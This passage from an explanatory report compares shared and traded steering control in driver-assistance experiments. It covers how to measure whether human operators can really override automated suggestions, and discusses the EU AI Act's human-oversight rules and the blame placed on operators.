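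Petermeijer finds gaps in both arguments. Little evidence shows that holding the wheel keeps a driver mentally involved, and after long use she might hold the wheel while thinking about something else. De Winter relies on the claim that human error causes nearly all crashes, but the law makes drivers responsible for their cars, so a crash counts as human error unless the car malfunctioned.

Petermeijer also notes that imperfect automation annoys people under both arrangements. In a test-track experiment that was still unpublished in 2022, the software steered a car too close to a parked one. Supervising drivers took over, which switched the automation off. Drivers who shared the steering could correct the path and keep the assistance, but had to push against the wheel. Drivers preferred sharing under these conditions.

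### Where the two sides agree

De Winter and colleagues conclude that the better arrangement depends on how complex the surroundings are:

| Surroundings | Preferred arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a quiet motorway | Trading | The car can recognise its limits early and give the driver time to take over |
| Moderately complex | Sharing | The automation can fail without notice, so the driver needs to be steering already |
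| Very complex, such as a crowded city centre | Manual control | Even shared guidance is wrong too often |

The time available to take over explains most of this pattern. One system on sale at the time, from Mercedes-Benz, could give drivers ten seconds' notice and let them do other things on certain stretches of motorway, but only at up to 60 km/h. In ten seconds a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and about 360 metres at 130 km/h, so at the higher speed it would have to recognise the problem from more than twice as far away to give the same notice.

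The three authors present the pattern as a hypothesis, and it is hard to apply on a real journey. A motorway can be simple for an hour and then become complex where roadworks begin. A driver who has been supervising would have to take over when, on their account, she should already have been steering. What counts as complex also depends on what the software can handle, so the boundaries will shift as it improves.

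Better software doesn't necessarily make supervision easier. De Winter and colleagues mention the "lumberjack hypothesis", which holds that the better automation performs in routine conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails. A driver who has gone a year without a failure will probably be less prepared for one than a driver who had to intervene yesterday.

### A direct test with silent failures

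*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, published in May 2026 by Ashwin George and colleagues at Delft, compares the two arrangements directly. Twenty-four drivers wore a virtual-reality headset and steered a simulated car along a two-way country road. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h and the other traffic moved at 40 km/h, so the drivers repeatedly had to pull into the oncoming lane to overtake.

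Each driver did one trial without automation and eight with it, four in each mode. The automation followed a recorded path that, at some point in every trial, led into the side of a motorcycle, as though the software had failed to detect it. No alarm sounded, so the driver had to notice the motorcycle and steer away.

In the sharing mode, the driver and the motor could both turn the wheel at all times. In the trading mode, taking over required very little strength, because the automation disengaged completely once the driver applied more than 0.2 N·m, or about 1 newton at the rim of an ordinary steering wheel. It began to re-engage after the driver's torque had stayed below that level for a second.

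The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the results varied across trials.

| Measure | Sharing compared with trading | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Time to react to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of interventions | Higher | 1.37 |
| Highest torque the driver used | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | 0.35 |
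| Conflict between the driver's torque and the motor's | No clear difference | 0.10 |

"Time to collision" is how long the car and the motorcycle would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, so a longer time is safer. The researchers had also expected less conflict under sharing but found no evidence of it. The smoothness of the car's path, the number of steering reversals and the distance from the recorded path didn't clearly differ either.

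These results favour sharing, but the evidence is weakest for time to collision, the measure closest to safety. The researchers compared the modes on eight measures, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. A simple correction for this would require a p-value below about 0.006 for each measure. Reaction time, peak torque and the number of interventions would meet that threshold, but time to collision, with a p-value of 0.03, would not. None of the measures counted actual collisions.

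#### Why the faster reactions are hard to interpret

In both modes, the researchers measured reaction time from the moment the motor's torque began to change sharply. Under trading, they measured until the driver pushed hard enough to switch the automation off, but under sharing, they measured only until her torque and the motor's began to oppose each other.

A driver already holding the wheel firmly may resist the motor as soon as it turns, whether or not she has noticed the motorcycle. Some of the apparent difference in reaction time may therefore come from her stiff arms. That stiffness could still help by slowing the swerve, but it isn't evidence that she recognised the failure sooner. The number of interventions has the same problem, because under sharing the researchers counted an intervention each time a conflict began.

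The driving conditions also limit what the experiment can show. George and colleagues deliberately used simple versions of both modes, without requests to take over or guidance that adapts to the driver. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, mostly students and researchers. George and colleagues warned them that the system was unfinished and could cause a collision, and every automated trial included a failure, so even those supervising had good reason to stay alert. On a real road, where failures are rare, supervisors might do much worse.

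The driver was also always right to intervene when the motorcycle was in danger, so the experiment couldn't count the crashes that automation prevents when the driver makes a mistake. Preventing those crashes is the main benefit de Winter claims for automation. George and colleagues recommend testing driver mistakes next.

#### What the drivers felt

After each trial, drivers rated their experience from 1 to 10. They tended to give sharing higher scores for having enough control, understanding the car, working with it, feeling safe and trusting it. The researchers treat these differences as tentative. Drivers felt about equally responsible in both modes, though some said they felt less responsible when the wheel forced them into a movement or when their hands were off it.

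The finding mentioned earlier, that drivers felt less understood when their torque conflicted with the car's, is stronger. It was the only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings that the researchers confirmed, and it would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests. But the car followed the same recorded path whatever the drivers did, so it didn't understand any of them. A designer might be able to make drivers feel understood just by tuning the forces, even if the software would still steer them into a motorcycle.

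Drivers who reacted more slowly reported a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. One possible explanation is that feeling in control made drivers complacent and therefore less attentive.

George and colleagues doubt that feeling in control makes drivers complacent, because drivers felt more in control when sharing the controls than when supervising, yet reacted faster. This comparison doesn't completely rule out complacency, since within either mode a driver could still react late on the occasions when she felt most in control. But the data don't establish complacency either, because drivers gave their ratings after the trial, and a late reaction may have caused the feeling of control. A driver who reacts late has to steer firmly and may remember having saved the situation, whereas one who reacts early needs only a small correction and may hardly notice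 making it.

The link might also be a coincidence, since its p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after correcting for 15 tests. To test for complacency, researchers would need to measure attention before the failure, for example by tracking drivers' eyes, and check whether those who felt more in control had been watching the road less.

### Other direct comparisons

Few other experiments compare sharing and trading control directly. One of them, *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019), studied how a car should return control to someone who has stopped driving. Thirty people sat in a moving simulator and did another task while the car drove along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h. The car then prompted them to take over, either 5 or 7 seconds before it reached a situation it couldn't handle.

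In the trading condition, the automation handed over all the steering as soon as the driver intervened, while in the sharing condition it continued to guide the wheel. Drivers with guidance held a steadier course but passed closer to the obstacle. They also had more conflict with the guidance when they had 5 seconds than when they had 7.

The design of the guidance probably explains the smaller gap. It planned every lane change to last four seconds. In the more urgent cases, a driver who needed two seconds to look up and take the wheel had only three left, so she had to steer more sharply than the planned path required, and the force that steadied ordinary lane changes limited her steering.

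The publisher's summary of a later article on the study (van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues, 2021, in *SAE Level-3 Automation*) is more favourable and reports that sharing improved safety. A steadier path can make a crash less likely, but a smaller gap can make one more likely, so the two results don't show whether sharing is safer overall. According to the article, the guidance should adapt to the urgency of the situation and to what the driver is trying to do.

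This experiment also didn't test the choice Abbink and de Winter were debating. The drivers had given up control completely before the car prompted them to take it back, and the guidance only changed what happened after that prompt. The experiment can't show whether steering all along would have made them notice the problem sooner.

#### Opening a drawer by remote control

Hofland (2018), in *Evaluating trading and sharing control for constraint motion tasks*, tested both arrangements in a simulated home. Twelve people used a remote-controlled robot arm to open a drawer. The software had the drawer's exact position in half of the attempts with automation, and in the rest the position was off by 4 centimetres, enough to make the robot miss the handle or jam.

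Under sharing, a weak spring guided the operator's hand along the software's path. Under trading, the robot moved by itself and the operator could take over by pressing the space bar, after which she had no guidance.

| | Manual control | Sharing | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, correct position | 6.7 s | 4.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Average time, wrong position | | 6.2 s | 9.3 s |
| Highest contact force, correct position | 61 N | 65 N | 20 N |
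| Highest contact force, wrong position | | 64 N | 63 N |
| Time touching the tabletop, wrong position | | 0.4 s | 1.4 s |

When the software had the wrong position, operators finished about three seconds sooner if they had been sharing control than if they had been supervising. The time the robot spent touching the tabletop suggests that supervisors took longer because they were slower to realise it had run into the table above the drawer. Depth was hard to judge on the two small camera views, but operators sharing control could feel the collision.

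Part of the difference may come from what happened after the operator corrected the mistake. Operators sharing control still had guidance that was wrong in only one direction and otherwise useful, while supervisors who took over lost all of it. A design that restored some guidance after a takeover might reduce the difference without requiring operators to share control from the start.

When the position was correct, trading control was no faster, because Hofland had limited the robot's speed to give people time to intervene. But the robot by itself was much gentler with the drawer. If the software were wrong one time in ten and people behaved as they did here, trading control would take only about 0.3 seconds longer per drawer on average. For a fragile object, the lower force might be worth the delay.

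People probably wouldn't behave the same way, however. These operators knew from experience that the robot was likely to fail, and Hofland expects supervisors to pay less attention if failures become rarer. The experiment also made taking over easier than it would be in a car, which keeps moving while its driver gets ready. When the operator pressed the space bar, the simulation froze and counted down before she had to act, and Hofland left this pause out of the results.

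### What happens when the guidance disappears?

A driver who shares control with her car must sometimes steer without help, because a sensor has failed or she has borrowed a different car. De Winter and Dodou argued in 2011 that these occasions matter more than small improvements in routine steering. Drawing on research into training, they warned that continuous guidance could produce after-effects and make it harder to retain driving skills. They recommended that cars assist only when the driver strays beyond acceptable limits.

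An after-effect occurs when someone who has adapted to a force keeps compensating for it after it stops. Suppose a bend needs 3 N·m of torque at the wheel, and the driver is used to supplying 1 N·m while the motor supplies 2. If the motor stops, she applies only a third of the torque the bend needs until she notices and steers harder.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter tested this in a 2015 simulator experiment with 32 drivers. In some trials, the guidance pushed continuously towards the centre of the lane, while in others it acted only when the car was more than half a metre from the centre. Near the end of each trial, the researchers switched the guidance off without warning.

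Both kinds of guidance prevented large errors, and continuous guidance also kept drivers closer to the lane centre while it was working. Drivers showed brief after-effects when the continuous guidance stopped, but not when the other kind did. This supports de Winter and Dodou's concern, but it also suggests that drivers recover quickly. Even a brief error could matter in a sharp bend or beside a cyclist.

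The 2015 experiment also doesn't show that a supervising driver would have coped better, because it compared kinds of guidance and did not compare sharing control with trading it. In the experiment by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation also stopped without warning, and the people who had been sharing the steering were the ones who stayed on the road. They may have had after-effects, but they were at least holding the wheel and steering.

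Guidance that acts only near a limit avoids the after-effect because the driver does most of the steering herself. But it doesn't keep her continuously informed about what the automation is going to do, which is the benefit Abbink wants from sharing. So a designer has to choose between giving the driver more help during normal driving and leaving her less to adjust to when the help stops.

### Do people forget how to do it themselves?

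Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, takes much longer to develop than an after-effect. It would make an override less likely to work even if the operator noticed the problem immediately. Trading seems more likely to cause deskilling, because a supervisor practises very little. De Winter argues that sharing may cause it too, because the driver never does the whole task alone.

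De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment by Ammons and others on how long such skills last. People practised keeping a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead despite repeated disturbances. Those who returned after a year or two were worse than when they had stopped, but recovered in about 15 minutes. A pilot could spend that time in a training simulator, but a driver with two seconds to correct a car would have no time to relearn the skill.

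People generally remember continuous movements, like steering, better than procedures with separate steps. So after years of automation, a driver might still steer well but forget how to switch off a faulty system. If so, practising the override procedure may be at least as important as practising driving.

Evidence from working operators is limited. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) found that short-haul airline pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often. But the two groups flew aircraft of different sizes, and the long-haul pilots may never have had as much practice. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, some Tesla owners said that after getting used to Autopilot they felt uncomfortable or even a little scared in an ordinary car. They may have lost skill, or they may only have lost confidence.

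De Winter also cites research on learning movements, which has generally found that physically guiding someone's hand doesn't help them learn and can hinder it. This is a good reason to be cautious about giving learner drivers strong guidance, but it is weaker evidence about experienced drivers, who already know how to steer and only need to retain the skill.

He suggests that sharing could be even worse than trading in the long run, because drivers would have to switch between an ordinary wheel and one whose forces vary. He calls the opposite claim, that sharing protects skills better, "entirely speculative". His own suggestion is also speculative, since practising with varying forces might either confuse drivers or teach them to adapt.

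No long-term studies appear to compare the two arrangements. To find out which preserves skills better, researchers would need to assign some drivers to share control, some to supervise and some to drive manually, probably for many months, and then test them all without assistance. De Winter and colleagues point out how hard it is to find people who will agree to avoid automation for that long. George and colleagues gave their participants about 14 minutes of driving in the main experiment, and acknowledge that people may behave differently after days of use.

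The closest evidence on sharing is the month-long study mentioned earlier, in which Volvo drivers grew more disengaged even though the steering assistance was designed for them to keep their hands on the wheel. De Winter classifies that assistance as haptic shared control. The study didn't compare these drivers with drivers using a traded design or test how well they could drive once the assistance was gone.

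## How can one tell whether the operator really has control?

Most organisations can't run a simulator experiment on their own staff, but they usually have a log of what the software suggested and what the operator did. The override rate is the easiest figure to calculate from this log. As with drug alerts, though, a high or low rate proves very little about whether the operator has control.

### Two operators with the same override rate

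Suppose software makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 50 are wrong. Two operators each override 60 suggestions, so both have an override rate of 6%.

| | First operator | Second operator | Nobody overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Right suggestions rejected | 15 of 950 | 55 of 950 | 0 of 950 |
| Errors that remain | 20 | 100 | 50 |

The figures in the last row are based on the assumption that rejecting a wrong suggestion always corrects the error and rejecting a right one always causes an error. On that assumption, the first operator removes 60% of the software's errors, while the second doubles them. Rejecting 60 suggestions at random would catch three wrong ones on average, so the second operator is hardly doing better than chance.

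Two rates separate these operators. One is the share of wrong suggestions that the operator rejects, h, and the other is the share of right suggestions that she accepts, a. The first operator scores 90% and 98.4%, and the second 10% and 94.2%. If w is the share of suggestions that are wrong, the override rate is

R = wh + (1 − w)(1 − a)

and the share of cases that end in error is

E = w(1 − h) + (1 − w)(1 − a)

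Rejecting a wrong suggestion raises the override rate (R) and lowers the error rate (E), but rejecting a right one raises both. A high override rate can therefore accompany many errors or few. Neither the share of wrong suggestions rejected (h) nor the share of right suggestions accepted (a) is enough by itself, because an operator can get a perfect h by rejecting everything or a perfect a by accepting everything.

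Overriding reduces errors only if wh is greater than (1 − w)(1 − a), which is the same as

h / (1 − a) > (1 − w) / w

When 5% of suggestions are wrong, the right-hand side is 19, so the operator must be at least 19 times as likely to reject a wrong suggestion as a right one. The first operator is 57 times as likely to do so, and the second is less than twice as likely.

This threshold rises as the software improves. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, the threshold would be 99. With the same skill, the first operator would then leave about 17 errors, while the software alone would leave 10. She might still be worth employing. For example, if a missed mistake does ten times as much harm as a needless override, her 17 errors do about a quarter as much harm as the software's 10.

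Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate an operator's ability to tell right suggestions from wrong ones from her general readiness to reject. Their usual measure of the ability is

d′ = z(h) − z(1 − a)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The first operator has a d′ of 3.4 and the second 0.3, and pure guessing gives zero. The measure is useful for judging training. If a warning about automation bias makes operators reject more of everything, h goes up but d′ may not change.

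How often operators accept a system's recommendations is weak evidence of whether they have control. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an external audit of VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that officers followed VioGén's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS, which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, thinks this raises questions about whether officers were using independent judgement. But the figure would be the same whether they rejected exactly the 5% of recommendations that were wrong or an unrelated 5%.

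### Which suggestions were wrong?

To calculate the two rates, someone has to establish which suggestions were wrong, including those the operator accepted. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suggestions were wrong and the operator overrode only one of them. A review of the overrides alone would give the operator a perfect score, despite the 49 missed mistakes. Studies that judged whether doctors' overrides of drug alerts were appropriate have this gap.

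The missed mistakes are among the suggestions that the operator accepted. If a reviewer checks 100 of the 940 suggestions that each operator accepted, she will find on average about five mistakes that the second operator missed, but she has a 57% chance of finding none that the first operator missed. A sample of this size can reveal a poor operator, but it is too small to measure how well a good one performs.

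The EDPS warns that sampling also comes too late to prevent harm, because reviewers look at decisions that have already taken effect. It adds that sampling can miss errors affecting a small group of people. It recommends checking more cases where the risk is high or the software's output is uncertain. Reviewers who do this must then adjust their figures, because doubtful cases will contain more mistakes than ordinary ones.

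People sometimes disagree about whether an operator was wrong to accept a suggestion. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses software that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider considers a result fair if the selection rate for a minority group is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The software picks three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. The employer might still consider it fair, since inviting one more woman would make the numbers equal, and a court applying discrimination law might use neither standard.

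### Planting mistakes on purpose

A tester who plants the mistakes knows the right answers in advance. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, software that adds realistic fake threats to X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them.

The EDPS recommends such methods mainly because they keep people alert, which also makes them less suitable for a short test. Screeners will probably be more vigilant during the test than after it, because they encounter threats more often. If an airport plants threats permanently, however, it measures how well screeners perform in their normal work.

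Testing whether operators can override a bad suggestion requires planting one, such as by having an aid mark a dangerous bag as safe or recommend the wrong dose. The test should include errors that trigger no alarm, so that operators have to notice them on their own. The tester also has to be able to stop the mistake from causing harm. A hospital can use fictitious patients, but driving tests need a simulator or a closed track, because nobody should plant a steering fault on a public road.

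The planted mistakes should be about as rare as mistakes in real work. They were more frequent in the Delft comparison of shared and traded control, where drivers met a failure about every two minutes. An operator's first planted failure is the most informative, because afterwards she knows the system can fail.

Tests should also use realistic workloads and hours. An hour in a quiet laboratory shows what an operator can do under good conditions. To find out what a nurse can do at the end of a night shift, the tester has to observe her then, with the usual interruptions.

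Finally, the test needs a comparison group that handles the same cases without suggestions. Suppose operators with an aid catch 40% of the dangerous prescriptions that it wrongly marks as safe. If unaided operators catch 70% of the same prescriptions, the aid is suppressing operators' judgement, but if unaided operators also catch 40%, the cases are just difficult. Testing the software alone as well shows whether the operator adds anything.

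The EDPS describes field experiments on hiring and lending by the EU's Joint Research Centre that have some of these features. About 1,400 professionals took part, some with AI recommendations and some without. One version of the AI was designed to reduce discrimination and the other wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, so their freedom to refuse did little to filter out discrimination. They also tended to put their company's interests before fairness, so some may have noticed the unfairness and accepted it. A test that only measured whether they noticed the unfairness would not detect this.

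No single measure covers everything that an override requires:

| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions rejected | Whether mistakes get through | Whether the operator rejects good advice too |
| Right suggestions accepted | Whether she preserves the benefit of the aid | Whether she checks anything |
| Where she looks, and when | Whether she could have seen the problem | Whether she understood it |
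| Time to first response | How soon she opposes the machine | Whether she meant to, or was just holding the wheel stiffly |
| Time to an effective correction | Whether she acts soon enough | Which step delayed her |
| Force she applies | Whether she can overpower a motor | Whether she would realise that she needs to |
| Harm that results | What matters most in the end | Near misses, and failures that luck made harmless |

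A tester can combine these to find where overrides fail. If operators look at the wrong dose and still approve it, a more prominent display probably won't help. If they reject it but the pump has already started, they need more time or a faster way to stop the pump. The 50-newton limit on steering force addresses only one row of the table.

### Why rare failures need large samples

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its doctors miss fewer than 5% of the software's wrong suggestions. It would need to plant about 59 wrong suggestions, even if the doctors catch every one, because doctors who miss 5% would still catch 59 in a row about 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong, the doctors would have to handle about 59,000 suggestions to encounter 59 wrong ones.

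Comparing two designs takes even more data. If operators catch 90% of failures with one design and 80% with the other, researchers need about 200 failures per design to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the same failure rate as before, that requires 400,000 suggestions.

Researchers can spread the testing over many operators, which also lets them give each person only one or two unexpected failures. But this only measures the group's average. An average of 50% could mean that every operator catches half of the failures or that half of the operators catch all of them, and an employer deciding whom to train would want to know which.

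The other shortcut is to make failures more common, as most of the experiments described so far have done. Researchers could partly correct for this by testing several rates, such as one failure in 20, in 100 and in 500. If operators catch a smaller share of failures as they become rarer, the result at one in 20 overstates how many they would catch in real work. The trend would still be only a guide to what happens at one in 10,000.

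### Feeling in control

It would be much easier to ask operators whether they feel in control. Psychologists call this feeling the sense of agency, the experience of initiating an action and controlling its effects.

Researchers can also measure the sense of control indirectly. In one method, people press a key, hear a tone a moment later and judge the interval between them. When their own action produced the tone, people tend to perceive the interval as shorter than it was, an effect called intentional binding. Another effect, sensory attenuation, makes people's own actions feel weaker than they are.

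An operator's feeling of control can be wrong because it depends partly on whether events match what she intended. Suppose a driver turns left at the same moment as the automation, which would have turned left whatever she did. The car goes where she meant it to, so she may feel that she steered it. She would discover her mistake only if she tried to go right.

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reports that drivers who reacted later to a failure tended to report more control, which illustrates how loosely ratings and performance can be connected. George and colleagues suggest sensory attenuation as one reason. Their exploratory analysis also found that drivers sharing the steering tended to report more control in trials where they fought the motor more. That result needs repeating, since the researchers tested many relationships without correcting for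 chance findings, but it would make sense if resistance reminds drivers that they are steering.

In their written comments, drivers said that easy overriding and constant access to the wheel made them feel in control, while forces against their intentions and abrupt handovers made them feel less in control. Only a test with a deliberately introduced failure would show whether drivers can actually control a car that feels controllable.

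Feeling in control still matters for other reasons. George and colleagues cite research in which the sense of agency declined as automation increased, and people who felt they hadn't caused an action were less willing to accept moral responsibility for it. An operator who doesn't feel in control may also wait for the machine to correct itself. A sensible test would therefore ask operators to rate their control before planted failures, then compare the ratings with what they did. Those who feel fully in control but miss most failures are in the most dangerous position, because they have no reason to ask for help.

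### Meaningful human control

Control over a machine can also mean more than one operator's power to stop it. The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in debates about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person might approve an attack without really deciding on it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later proposed two conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

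Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. When the driver moves out to pass a cyclist, she does so to leave him room, as lawmakers also want. Lane-keeping software that pulls her back because it has detected only a lane marking responds to neither her reason nor the lawmakers', even if she can easily overpower it.

Tracing requires that people can trace responsibility for what the system does to at least one human, who need not be the driver. An engineer who chose the software's target path, or a manager who released the software despite known faults, may be responsible for a particular movement of the wheel.

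These conditions are too abstract for a designer to test directly. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues therefore proposed four properties that a system under meaningful human control should have. The first adds moral limits on where people ought to use a system to its operational design domain, an engineering term for the conditions in which it should work.

| Property | What it could mean for lane keeping |
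|---|---|
| The designers define a moral operational design domain, and the system has ways of staying within it | The system doesn't steer through roadworks where it can't identify the lane |
| Human and automation have compatible representations of the situation and each other | The driver knows what the car has detected, and the car recognises that she is making room for a cyclist |
| The humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome | She can notice a wrong movement, judge it and correct it in time |
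| Each action can be linked to at least one human who is aware of their responsibility | The driver knows that she must supervise the steering, and the manufacturer has named someone who answers for the software |

Final control is mainly a matter of the third property. The second makes that control easier to achieve, because a driver who knows what the car has detected can judge its suggestions more quickly.

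Meaningful human control and final control can also conflict. A car that refused to exceed the speed limit would respond to the lawmakers' reasons, and people could trace its behaviour to whoever set the rule. It might satisfy both conditions for meaningful human control while taking authority away from a driver rushing someone to hospital. The framework allows for several people with relevant reasons, but a designer still has to decide whose reasons should prevail. Even if a manufacturer claims that a system is under meaningful human control, the driver's ability to override it still needs to be tested.

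Researchers are at an early stage of measuring these properties. George and colleagues note that earlier evaluations relied on crash analyses or on interviews that weren't designed for the purpose. Their questionnaire covered the last three properties, with only one question each for sufficient control and responsibility. They present it as an example, not a complete measure.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

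Article 14 of the EU's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many uses in areas such as hiring, credit and education. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. These abilities correspond fairly closely to the conditions for a working override:

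| Condition | What the overseer must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Notice | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour |
| Judge | Interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias |
| Prevail | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output; intervene, or stop it in a safe state |
| Have enough time | Not mentioned |

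A court could still consider how much time the overseer has when deciding whether oversight is effective. An analyst with five seconds per case can disregard an output but can hardly interpret it. The article also sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer should catch.

The EU AI Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it. If each would miss 20% of false matches and their mistakes were unrelated, only 4% would get past both. This benefit depends on the checks being separate. The EDPS points out that if neither person knows the other's answer, the first judgement can't influence the second. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

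#### When it applies

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules:

| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, covered by the laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

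The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. Lawmakers justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has sold one unit in time can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

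Article 14 also won't apply directly to most of the steering systems discussed so far. Cars and aircraft come under laws in Section B of Annex I, and the European Union says the Act mostly doesn't apply directly to AI systems covered by that section. The laws for each sector will incorporate corresponding requirements later. For now, a driver's power to override depends on vehicle rules such as the UN regulations. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

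The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that its provider intends only to assist users or offer convenience. This keeps harmless features out of the rules, but a suggestion can influence a dangerous decision even if its provider regards it as a convenience.

### Is awareness of automation bias a remedy?

The Act requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to reduce it. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify overseers of the bias, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. Such a paragraph would probably achieve little, since explaining the bias to the students in Skitka's study prevented only some of their errors.

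The duty also falls on the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls many of the causes, such as workload, shift length and training. A bank could buy well-designed software and still give each employee 400 loan applications a day to check with it.

Laux and Ruschemeier reply that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority and to support them. Laux and Ruschemeier think this can plausibly be read as giving deployers a share of the duty. Their interpretation would make the law much stronger, but courts may give more weight to the narrower wording about awareness.

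Even on the stronger reading, a single bad decision would rarely prove a breach. An employee who approved a wrong credit score may have deferred to the software or made the same mistake on her own. Proving bias usually takes many decisions, and re-creating the conditions in an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine the training materials and the time stamps on decisions. An expert could conclude without an experiment that an employee who approved 300 applications in an hour wasn't reading them.

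They also warn that a provider worried about liability could overcorrect by designing its system to make overseers doubt everything. The provider would comply with the awareness rule, but the deployer and the people affected would be harmed when overseers rejected good suggestions. In the earlier example, the second operator made 55 of her 100 errors by rejecting correct suggestions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a deliberate preference for human error over machine control. That preference would be easier to defend if the person exercising the autonomy also suffered the consequences of the error, but in lending or hiring they usually fall on somebody else.

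They propose that technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people and AI interact, including biases other than automation bias. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers would impose the cost on every high-risk system. The sample sizes above support that doubt. A regulator could reasonably require full tests for systems that can cause serious harm and accept a checklist for others, as long as nobody treats a completed checklist as proof that operators catch mistakes.

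A provider may be able to avoid Article 14 because some systems in the listed areas don't count as high-risk. One example is a system that is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge this for themselves before selling the system. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them, so it can influence them much more than intended.

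That influence matters more under data protection law. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether a bank's lending decision depended decisively on the company's score. If it did, producing the score could count as an automated decision even though someone at the bank formally made the final choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Article 14 and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

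### Responsibility without control

Formal oversight can make an operator responsible for mistakes that she had little chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

Employers can deprive operators of real control without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups to decide how much help they received. Advisers were allowed to change the result, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A low override rate in such an office would show that staff followed instructions, so it couldn't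 be used to judge whether the algorithm was right.

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a computer system compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing these notices, but targets rewarded them for issuing a large number, and many went out without proper review.

These cases explain why Sterz and colleagues, whose work the EDPS uses, require more than a working override for effective oversight. An overseer needs a way to intervene and the information to judge the system's decisions. She also needs real freedom to act and what they call "fitting intentions", a commitment to reducing the risks. An employee who can stop an unfair debt notice, but would miss her target by doing so, lacks that freedom.

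Some operators do deserve blame. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US investigators found that her distraction had prevented her from acting in time, and that Uber hadn't done enough to make sure its drivers were supervising the cars. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She chose to watch television, but Uber had relied on her attention as a safeguard in a job where long, uneventful drives made inattention likely.

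The AI Act's defenders can point out that Article 14 places its duties on providers and doesn't make the overseer liable. The article also describes oversight as especially relevant to risks that remain after the other requirements have been met, so a provider can't use a human checker to excuse inaccurate software. The EDPS, though it offers no legal interpretation, similarly says that employers should not use overseers as scapegoats and should investigate the whole system after a failure, including the number of alerts and the procedures.

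Neither the Act nor the EDPS paper settles how much blame an individual operator should bear, but tests with planted failures could help decide. Suppose that in a realistic test, 80% of trained operators miss a certain type of wrong suggestion. If an operator later misses the same type in real work, her employer has little basis for calling her negligent. The employer and the provider, however, knew from the test that the human check would usually fail. If instead 98% of operators caught it in the test and she missed it while watching television, the case against her is much stronger.
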